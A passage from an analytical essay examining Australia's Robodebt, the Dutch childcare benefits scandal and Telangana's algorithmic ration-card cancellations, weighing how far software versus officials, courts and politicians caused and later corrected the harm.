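Carney thinks the departments were "gaming" the tribunal. A department that normally appealed quickly appealed none of these rulings, and disorganisation explains that less well than it could explain a manager missing a particular ruling. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman also quotes, wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or by appealing them and getting a final answer.

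In September 2017, six months after his first ruling, Carney learned by email that the government would not renew his appointment. Holmes said there was not enough evidence to infer that anyone had removed him to prevent scrutiny. Carney was pleased, because he could now criticise the scheme in public. His article *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018) argued that Centrelink had always had the duty to establish a person's real earnings. Another tribunal member relied on the article in a ruling that year, and this time Human Services referred the case to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft advice of August 2018 concluded that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Nobody had the draft finalised, and nobody acted on it.

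The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could also have checked the scheme. He began examining Robodebt in early 2017 and asked whether it was legal. Social Services had 2014 advice from its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials first gave him only a newer, more favourable opinion. When he pressed for the earlier one, they falsely told him that the scheme had changed since that advice. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

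### Who chose it and who kept it going

Staff at Human Services came up with Robodebt, but they worked for a government that had made its wishes clear. The conservative Coalition had won the 2013 election promising to control the budget. In 2014 the Social Services minister proposed a government-wide plan to recover debts that included data matching and online self-service as options. His successor, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

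The next month, Human Services sent Morrison a brief warning that the scheme would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the idea and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March they had written a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and it claimed that the way Centrelink assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer relied on averaging. She also observed that a law permitting averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

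Officials and ministers had several more chances to recognise the problem.

| When | Legal warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers: averaging may not be consistent with the law | Put a proposal to Cabinet that left averaging out |
| From 2016 | Tribunal members: averaging alone does not prove a debt | Corrected individual cases and appealed none |
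| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, in draft: the law does not permit it | Left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers: no basis for the debt in a Federal Court case | Recalculated that debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General: averaged data cannot establish a debt without further evidence | Ended debts based solely on averaging in November |

The government's conduct after December 2016 reflects worse on it than the original decision. By then newspapers had reported many obviously wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The national council for welfare charities had written to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. Holmes thinks the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality became apparent in early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then. Ministers attacked the critics instead.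 The people in charge were still able to stop Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its problems, then resumed it after the Ombudsman's favourable report.

This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases for the reading that politicians and senior officials chose the harm, or at least chose not to find out about it. Officials' decision to hide legal advice can be explained without a theory of runaway systems. It is harder to establish what individual ministers knew. The Royal Commission criticised Morrison for failing to make "obvious" inquiries about the missing legislation, in a chapter that was sealed until 2026 and is quoted by WSWS (2026), a socialist news site. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that the anti-corruption commission found he had not acted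 corruptly, and that it attributed his failure to see that his advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison said in a statement of 11 March 2026 that this cleared him of misleading Cabinet. But a minister can be careless without being corrupt, so the anti-corruption commission's finding doesn't settle whether he should have made those inquiries.

Part of the story resembles Niu's account of emperors who ruled through documents that other people controlled. Cabinet approved the scheme based on a false description, and the Ombudsman cleared it based on a false explanation. But officials controlled these documents, and they misled their superiors without any help from software. Ministers didn't get what they wanted either. Well before the scheme ended, the government had to accept that it would never reach the promised savings.

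### The test case and the payments

The scheme ended only after recipients took it to the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public and binding. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department tried to end the case before a ruling by recalculating the debt as zero. In a 2018 article quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2018), Carney had already listed Centrelink's settlement of potential test cases, and a shortage of free legal help, among the reasons the law had not stopped Robodebt.

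Deanna Amato brought a second case the same year. In September, while her case was pending, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt by itself. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis alone. Eight days later the government settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration that her debt was invalid. The two lawsuits achieved more than a few years of tribunal victories had, although neither reached a contested judgment.

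Recipients had already begun a class action, and in May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel what others still owed. Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, the government settled the remaining claims for A$112 million. That sum covered interest on the money it had taken and the lawyers' costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

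Voters had more influence on what came next than on the halt. The Labor Party promised a Royal Commission during the 2022 election campaign, won, and set one up that August. A year after Holmes's report, the claimants' lawyers used evidence she had uncovered to appeal against the first settlement, arguing that senior officials had committed misfeasance in public office (knowingly or recklessly abusing official power) (iTnews, *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*). The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025.

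Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the original agreement and approved the new one on 23 June 2026. The summary of his judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), calls Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration" and refers to "ministerial incompetence". About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement comes to A$548.5 million with costs and brings the total cost of Robodebt to more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

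AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that the payments were due by the end of the year. Parliament passed a law the same month so that the money would not reduce anyone's benefits. In August, the company that had financed the lawsuit went to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). By then, some people had waited eleven years since the first debts.

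### Consequences for officials and for the rules

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023, and the commission began investigating in April 2025. In March 2026, it found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

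Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to its investigators. Both had already retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The other investigations Holmes recommended, including those by the police and professional bodies, had also finished by April 2026.

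The government accepted, in full or in principle, 56 of the 57 recommendations listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. These included publishing important first-tier welfare rulings, alerting senior officials to significant rulings, and considering a new legal framework and an oversight body for automated decisions. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Carney believes these reforms have restored adequate ways to correct an individual's case. He thinks they do much less to prevent errors that, like Robodebt's, affect thousands of people at once. Australia has since introduced or resumed other automated welfare systems.

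An early sign of how departments would treat the tribunal came that same October. For 16 years, in an unintentional error separate from Robodebt, Centrelink had misallocated people's earnings between benefit fortnights. In August 2024 a tribunal ruling cast doubt on how Social Services was recalculating the resulting debts. In October the department announced that it would review them according to its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's. Unlike under Robodebt, the department stated this position publicly.

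## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: harsh rules applied by people and software

Unlike Michigan's unemployment agency, the Dutch tax authority kept officials in charge of deciding who had committed fraud. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the authority still wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters between 2012 and 2018 and demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them. Some parents lost their jobs or homes.

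Software controlled only some of the steps that led parents into ruinous debt. A strict reading of the benefit law determined the size of the debt, and officials and judges upheld that reading for years. Still, people often describe the scandal as a failure of algorithms, and Bouwmeester himself writes of an anti-fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm.

### A small shortfall and a full repayment

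The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 to help parents who work or study pay for registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the government covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for families on low incomes and 33.3 per cent for those on high incomes, and parents pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, works out the correct amount later, and claims back any excess.

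Under this arrangement, any family whose income rises may have to repay some of the benefit. But if parents could not show that they had paid their whole share, the tax authority treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. Blokker calls this approach "all or nothing" in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*. Parents could also lose the entire year's benefit over a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider.

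Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 in a year, and each pays €100 too little of its own share. A proportional rule would recognise costs of €11,900 and recalculate the benefit on that amount. For the low-income family, the benefit due would be

0.96 × €11,900 = €11,424.

The family received €11,520, so it would owe €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule it owed the full €11,520.

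| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Benefit paid in advance | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,004 |
| Amount the family paid | €380 | €7,904 |
| Repayment under a proportional rule | €96 | €33 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €11,520 | €3,996 |

The poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same €100 mistake because it received more help. After three such years, it would owe €34,560.

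Amnesty International reports that the tax authority assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking, if an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had either received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. The parent then had to repay the whole sum at once instead of in instalments. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Officials were using a sum of money in place of a judgment about the parent's state of mind, much as Michigan's software treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

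A clerk could have applied all of these rules by hand. But the tax authority had automated much of the work of granting, paying and reclaiming benefits, which made it cheaper to apply the rules to large numbers of families. Bouwmeester reports that, when designing the scheme, legislators may have paid little attention to whether it was workable because they were too optimistic about what future computer systems would do. They did foresee that parents would make mistakes in their estimates, and deliberately left the financial risk with the parents.

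Dutch social security laws generally contain a hardship clause, which lets officials soften a decision when the result would be unreasonable. The Council of State, the government's main adviser on legislation, warned that this law needed one to prevent "grave injustices". The government left the clause out, and parliament accepted that.

Scholars disagree about how much the law is to blame. Some think its severity made the scandal likely, while others argue that it always allowed officials and judges to consider whether a repayment was proportionate. The second view has better support, because the highest administrative court eventually interpreted the same law as allowing this. If this view is right, officials could have stopped making all-or-nothing demands years earlier without new legislation.

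### What the model selected and what officials decided

In 2013 the tax authority adopted a risk classification model, software that scored applications for the benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's account draws mainly on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The designers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and could adjust itself as it processed more cases.

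The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores. It sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review and immediately suspended the parents' payments. For the low-income family in the example, that meant losing €960 a month before anyone had established that something was wrong.

The official could see that an application had a high score but not why. She asked the parent for more evidence and could then label the parent a fraudster over even a minor error. Parents who asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong often got no answer.

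| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Approving applications with low scores | The model |
| Selecting applications for checks | The model, or officials searching by hand |
| Suspending payments after selection by the model | An automatic consequence of selection |
| Labelling a parent a fraudster | An official |
| Reclaiming the whole year's benefit | Officials, following the all-or-nothing rule |
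| Assuming intent or gross negligence | A fixed threshold that the tax authority had chosen |

Both the model and the officials used nationality. One of the model's risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected this, and a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch does seem to depend on nationality. Bouwmeester describes the factor as a second nationality. Amnesty International's description is probably more exact, because it follows the regulator's findings about the model. Under that description, a person with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would presumably have counted as Dutch.

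Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Because the model was trained on applications that officials had already judged, it could also have reproduced their prejudices. The cabinet later admitted that the tax authority was more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

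The tax authority also had to show that it was seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This gave officials a reason to claim back as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

Nobody has established how many of the families came under suspicion because of the model. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal. According to Bouwmeester, the wrongful accusations began in 2012, a year before the tax authority adopted it. In one of the best-known groups of cases, officials investigating a childminding agency stopped the benefits of 232 families who had used it. The National Ombudsman condemned the families' treatment in August 2017.

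The Dutch case offers little evidence that AI disempowered people by displacing human decision-makers. Officials may have trusted high scores too readily, as human reviewers of software often do, but they could still decide that a parent had made an honest mistake. The all-or-nothing rule limited their discretion more, because it left them no way to ask for only €96. Without the model, the tax authority would still have ruined families, though perhaps fewer and with a different mix of nationalities.

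At least one official did exercise judgment. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly towards parents in the childminding case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only years later. Palmen is now the state secretary (a junior minister) responsible for compensating the victims. Her superiors' choice not to correct a mistake she had pointed out fits the rival reading much better than a story about officials who had lost control of their software.

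### A court that agreed with the tax authority

A parent who disputed a repayment could file an objection with the tax authority, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State. Formally, parents had full recourse, because the judges could overturn a decision and the tax authority had to comply.

The Ombudsman found in 2017 that the tax authority had handled many objections poorly, in some cases taking several years, and had ignored financial hardship. The tax authority also obstructed parents who tried to reapply, so a parent waiting for an answer might lose both the old benefit and the new one.

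Parents who went to court still faced the strict reading of the law. Some district courts, including Rotterdam's in 2013, tried a milder reading, but Bouwmeester writes that the Council of State consistently overruled them on appeal.

These rulings also protected the policy. The Australian government carried on after tribunal members told it that its method was unlawful, but the Dutch tax authority had a ruling from the highest administrative court that the law required its method. The tax authority therefore had no legal reason to reconsider, and an official who doubted the policy would have had to argue against the case law as well as against her manager.

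Opaque software had little to do with the courts' failure to protect parents. Even without understanding the risk model, a judge could see that it was harsh for a parent to lose €11,520 over a missing €100, and had the power to intervene. But for years the judges missed the pattern across cases, because each appeal concerned one family and one set of missing payments. In January 2021 the president of the Council of State acknowledged that the courts had gone along with the failures of the legislature and the government for too long.

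Bouwmeester discusses two explanations for the judges' attitude. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, thought that a tradition of deferring to parliament had contributed. Critics have also argued that the Council of State was not independent enough from the other branches of government. The Council's own history makes the second explanation plausible. As adviser, it had warned that the law needed a hardship clause, but its judges then applied the law as though parliament's refusal to add one settled the matter.

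On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position in two judgments. It held that the law let the tax authority decide how much to reclaim, and that the harm to a parent must not be out of proportion to the purpose of the decision. Bouwmeester credits the courts with an important part in ending the scandal. But if the wrongful accusations ran from 2012 to 2018, as he says, most of the damage came before these judgments, and newspapers and members of parliament had already made the parents' situation widely known. A hardship clause followed in 2020.

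On 5 February 2020, less than four months after those judgments, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the law authorising another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI combined data held by different public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, and those people did not know that the state had profiled them. It was separate from the childcare scandal, in which the tax authority had its own model, although Blokker treats SyRI as the system behind the scandal. Five civil society organisations, a trade union and two public figures had sued the state in 2018. The court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Because the claimants challenged the legislation directly,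 they did not have to win one debt at a time, as the childcare parents had tried to do. Their legal task was also easier because no higher court had spent years approving SyRI.

### Support from every party

In 2013 news broke that a Bulgarian criminal organisation had been defrauding the Dutch benefits system, and politicians demanded action. The government proposed a law with tougher checks and penalties. The Council of State warned that it would weaken claimants' legal position and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. Even the state secretary for finance said that such a rigid policy might hurt innocent people. According to Bouwmeester, most members who spoke wanted even stricter rules. Both chambers passed the law unanimously, within six months of their debate on the Bulgarian fraud.

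The unanimous vote is strong evidence on the test of direction, because elected politicians from every party wanted a harder approach to fraud and the tax authority gave them one. They had not asked it to treat honest parents as criminals, but they had heard explicit warnings that this could happen. It would be misleading to say the bureaucracy had escaped political control.

Control failed in a different way once the damage began, because for a long time only a few members of parliament did much about the critical reports the Ombudsman published in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The most persistent were Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in government from 2017, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party. They worked from documents and parents' accounts, as did the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL.

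The cabinet routinely refused requests for documents on the ground that they contained officials' "personal opinions on policy", and for a long time it gave parliament incomplete information about the use of nationality. Members of parliament could still ask questions, but they could not reconstruct who had decided what. Bouwmeester therefore blames both the government, for hiding information, and parliament, for passing a law without enough protection for claimants and then failing to act on public warnings. He adds that such failures look more obvious in hindsight, and he does not examine what happened inside the tax authority.

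In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that "fundamental principles of the rule of law have been violated". Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation had limited consequences for its members, because an election was already due in March and ministers stayed on as caretakers until a new government took office. Rutte's party came first in that election, as it had in the previous one, and in January 2022 he formed another government with the same three partners.

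The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result was not a clear verdict on the scandal. Voters also could not easily punish a particular party, since every party in parliament in 2013 had voted for the tougher law. They could reward individuals, and Omtzigt, the scandal's best-known critic, received more than 340,000 personal votes. In 2023 a new party he had founded, which promised better government, won 20 of the 150 seats. This gave him considerable influence for a while, but the party lost all its seats two years later. Elections did not remove the prime minister who had been in office throughout the scandal.

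A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, with powers to question witnesses under oath, reported in February 2024. It examined three decades of policy on benefit fraud and concluded that parliament, government and the courts had all failed to protect people. It warned that the scandal could happen again because the conditions that led to it were still largely in place. Its proposals went well beyond software and included letting courts test acts of parliament against the constitution, which Dutch judges may not do. The inquiry is evidence that explicit control still worked well enough to expose the failure in detail. Although the all-or-nothing rule has gone, the inquiry's warning is a reason not to count the Dutch case as a lasting reform.

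### Compensation as it stands in 2026

The government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. By 31 December 2025 it had assessed nearly everyone who applied, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as wronged | 43,753 |
| Average award in the main assessment | about €40,400 |
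| Formal objections filed, across all schemes | 19,903 |
| Objections closed | 11,200 |

Parents get back the amount they wrongly lost, plus 25 per cent of it as damages for financial harm and €500 for every half-year their problems lasted. If the mother in the low-income family received her first letter in mid-2014 and her assessment in mid-2024, her total would be €11,520 plus €2,880 plus €10,000, or €24,400. This is below the €30,000 minimum, so she would receive €30,000. In answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government says that about 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly the minimum, and that it had paid out over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

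The work was slow because it required the human attention that the tax authority had not given parents. Each parent got a personal case handler, who reconstructed what had happened year by year and listened to the parent's own account. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had applied and officials had completed only 2,352 full assessments. The extra attention changed many results, and officials recognised about 14,740 parents in the full assessment whom they had not recognised after a quick first check.

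Generous compensation also led to mistakes. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for actual victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back. If the sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims, which is close to the earlier estimate of 26,000. The official total of 43,753 recognised parents is therefore not a reliable measure of how many the tax authority wronged.

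Many parents also have claims for further damage, such as lost income or illness. They can use the government's online service, MijnHerstel, or SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that works out the damage from a parent's story. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the online service can make an offer within a month and the foundation takes three times as long, but four out of five parents choose the foundation. It closes about 300 claims a month and would need to close at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) cites a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claims.

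By October 2026 the government expected to miss the target. Palmen told parliament that another year would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). She did not want to extend the deadline, partly because parents were claiming penalty payments when the state exceeded legal time limits. Members from several parties complained that she had offered no concrete plan to speed things up.

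Money also cannot make up for what happened to families whose children the authorities took into care. The government had promised to reassess all of these families' files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. One couple in the report had only recently got both their daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from a foster family.

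## Telangana, India: food ration cards cancelled by data matching

People who lost their food rations in Telangana, a state in southern India, had far less help than the Dutch parents, who eventually got support from members of parliament and national newspapers, as well as a compensation scheme. The Telangana case tests whether democratic pressure reverses this kind of harm when the victims have little money and few lawyers.

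A ration card lets a household buy subsidised grain under India's food security law, which covers about two-thirds of the country's 1.4 billion people. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house with 12 relatives. With a card, she and her husband could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40, saving 468 rupees (roughly $5.60). In 2021, while her husband, a rickshaw puller, was dying of cancer, officials refused her a new card because software had recorded him as a car owner.

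### How a stranger's car could cost a family its rations

The software, Samagra Vedika, was developed by a private company, Posidex Technologies, and began in 2016 as a police tool for profiling people of interest in Hyderabad. The state also tried it on ration cards that year, and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

Samagra Vedika combines as many as 30 government databases, including those for vehicles, property, electricity connections and pensions. These databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so searching for identical entries would miss many real matches. Amnesty International (2024) explains that the system instead uses entity resolution, which estimates whether two records refer to the same person. The software first discards pairs of records that clearly don't match. It then scores how similar the remaining pairs are and groups the records it classifies as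 belonging to one person. It appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, but only names and addresses appear in every database.

Families qualify for a ration card only if they earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. They must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and nobody in the family may have a regular job. If Samagra Vedika links a family member to a record that breaks one of these rules, it marks the family as ineligible.

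The software treats two records as the same person if their match score is above a threshold. Posidex has not published its method, but a simplified example shows how a threshold can fail to separate false matches from true ones. Suppose the software scores names and addresses from 0 to 1 and takes the average. It compares a rickshaw puller with a stranger's car registration and gives 0.80 for the name and 0.90 for the address, an average of 0.85. It then compares a real car owner with his own registration, on which a clerk has misspelled his name, and gives 0.75 and 0.95, which also averages 0.85. Because the averages are equal, any threshold either removes both men from the ration list, as 0.80 would, or keeps both on it, as 0.90 would.

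The software had wrongly matched Bee's husband, Syed Ali, with a man called Syed Hyder Ali. S Q Masood, an activist who took the state to court over the cancellations, told The Siasat Daily that the software would treat two people with the same name in the same locality as one person.

A government that buys such a system to save money has a reason to set the threshold low, because a low threshold flags more ineligible families, though it also flags more eligible ones. Amnesty International notes that when Telangana presented Samagra Vedika to the World Bank, it listed the financial savings first and mentioned false accusations only much later.

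### Cancellations without notice

According to the Pulitzer Center, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications between 2014 and 2019, all without notice. But the Supreme Court's order refers to 1.9 million cancelled cards, and Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary* gives nearly 2.2 million.

Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these losses, since the count starts two years before the system existed. A state minister attributed 246,000 revoked cards to people who had returned to Andhra Pradesh when Telangana separated from it in 2014, according to The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families*. In Bee's case, the false car match explains why the state rejected her renewal application, but not why it had cancelled her original card five years earlier, in 2016.

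### What officials could change

Before 2016, officials visited applicants' homes and checked their documents. After that, the rules still required physical checks, but officials also had to look up the software's result before deciding. They could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Formally, this gave them more freedom to correct an error than Michigan's examiners had, though agreeing with the software took less work than overruling it.

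The Pulitzer Center reports that officials often sided with the software even after people had shown it was wrong. Journalists conducted over a dozen interviews and confirmed three false matches in person, which shows that this happened but not how often. Masood said that people used to get answers and guidance from local officials, "but now the officials just don't know". If he is right, officials still had the power to correct errors but no longer had the information they needed to do so.

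Bee got further than most. With help from Masood's organisation, a non-profit called ASEEM, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which was untrue according to the investigation. The software explains the first refusal, but officials chose the second ground themselves. A visit to her home might have settled both questions, but she said nobody came.

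Outsiders could not examine the system either. The state refused to release the source code because Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to test Posidex's general matching product with invented records, but the product cost too much. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that when Masood asked how accurate the system was, the civil supplies department referred him to the IT department, and he didn't get a satisfactory answer from Posidex.

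### The Supreme Court and the partial recheck

The Telangana High Court dismissed Masood's public-interest case in March 2021, saying it could grant no relief because the pandemic lockdown had ended. The Supreme Court of India called that dismissal "cryptic" in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022). On 27 April 2022 two Supreme Court judges ordered the state to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that they reminded the state's lawyers that the case was "not a luxury litigation".

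The judges also told the state's most senior civil servant to explain what checks, if any, officials had made before the cancellations. They did not order the state to stop using Samagra Vedika or to compensate anyone. They asked for the case to come back before them in three weeks, but in January 2024 Masood said the court was still hearing it. The court appears not to have issued a final ruling since.

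The most recent public figures on the recheck run only to July 2022.

| | Number | Share of cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | about 1,900,000 | 100% |
| Applications for a recheck | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 11% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |

Officials approved 7.5 per cent of the applications they had processed. The Pulitzer Center concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 per cent of the cards, but the figures don't support that minimum for all 1.9 million cancelled cards. About 37,000 families would qualify if the rate held for everyone who applied, and about 143,000 if it held for every cancelled card.

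I wouldn't rely on either estimate. Families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, which would make the error rate higher among applicants than among everyone else. But some eligible families may never have heard about the recheck, or may have given up after years of refusals. A family's circumstances could also have changed since it lost its card, so neither an approval nor a refusal in 2022 proves whether the original cancellation was correct. Bee's experience is another reason to be cautious about refusals.

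The judges had ordered field checks on all the cancelled cards, but the published results cover only families who applied. If the state checked nobody else, people who had lost their cards had to apply to get a review. Masood told South First that the state later informed the court of about one million new applications from people who had lost cards. He took this as proof that the technology had failed, but the applications alone don't show that the cancellations were wrong.

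Bee and at least four other women also brought individual cases to the High Court. The Reporters' Collective reports that the court found two of them eligible in November 2023, but that they still had to wait until the state next issued new cards. One of the two was Maher Bee. Officials had rejected her family for owning a car, although her husband is paralysed in one leg and cannot drive.

The courts acted before the press did in this case. Rebelo (2025) recounts in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* that the researcher Divij Joshi began looking into Samagra Vedika in 2019 or 2020. The pandemic interrupted the work, and he and two journalists later needed a grant and more than a year of research to finish it. This suggests that a similar system elsewhere could easily escape notice.

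### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in charge of IT, defended Samagra Vedika as a remedy for corruption. He told Al Jazeera that in-person checks had depended "on the discretion of officials", who had misused it. His argument is serious because Indian welfare schemes have a long history of officials diverting subsidies and of people claiming benefits they aren't entitled to. Officials could use the front-line discretion Lipsky described to take bribes as easily as to give people a sympathetic hearing. But the software did not end the corruption. Maher Bee said her family bought ration rice at 10 rupees a kilogram from dealers who had siphoned it from the scheme.

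The government initially said that all the cards it had cancelled belonged to fraudulent claimants and that cancelling them had saved large sums. Posidex advertises savings of "a few hundred crores" (several billion rupees) a year for a state. Neither has published data to support its claims. In the recheck, officials rejected more than nine in ten of the applications they processed, which partly supports the government's position, but the approvals disprove its claim that every cancelled card was fraudulent.

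Ranjan also put the system's accuracy at about 96 per cent in a public address described by The Reporters' Collective (2020). Even at that accuracy, many of the families it tagged could have been eligible. Suppose there are 9 million card-holding families, of whom 900,000 are ineligible, and the software classifies 96 per cent of each group correctly. It would catch 864,000 ineligible families and wrongly tag 324,000 eligible ones, so 27 per cent of the tagged families would be eligible. The true proportions are unknown, and we can't work out what share of the cancellations were wrong from an accuracy figure alone.

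In January 2024, Ranjan told South First that officials carried out individual checks when the system overlooked someone eligible, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one such case. By then, the High Court had found two women eligible and the state had approved 15,471 applications after rechecking them.

### New cards after an election

Voters did more than the courts to get people onto the ration list. In the 2023 state election the Congress party promised new cards, attacked the governing Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS) for failing to issue any in a decade, and won. The number of cards rose 17 per cent, from 8,995,282 when the government changed (Hyderabad News Hunt, *Telangana crosses one crore white ration cards*) to 10,542,188 by July 2026, covering 34 million people (Deccan Chronicle, *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*).

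The new government was also more generous with applicants, at least at first. According to official figures in Murthy's *Telangana* (2025), the state approved 369,095 applications and rejected 16,391 in the first half of 2025 and early July, with more than 2.4 million others still pending. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that teams visited applicants' homes to check for vehicles and look at electricity bills. The state kept its old eligibility rules, but the teams could see for themselves whether a family had a car.

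The Telangana case is good evidence for explicit control. Rations matter to most of the state's electorate, so parties compete for the votes of ration-card holders even though each has little money. In Australia, false debts affected a small minority. In 2025 K Kavitha, a politician from the BRS, which had governed Telangana during the earlier cancellations, accused the Congress government of planning to cancel more than 724,000 unused cards (Telangana Today's *Kavitha raises concern over Congress government’s attempt to cancel 7.24 lakh ration* (2025)).

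But the pressure was for more cards rather than for a better way to correct errors. Telangana partly repaired the harm, though in January 2024 the new government was still assessing applications with Samagra Vedika, the system that had contributed to it. It is unclear from the totals how many wrongly excluded families got their cards back.
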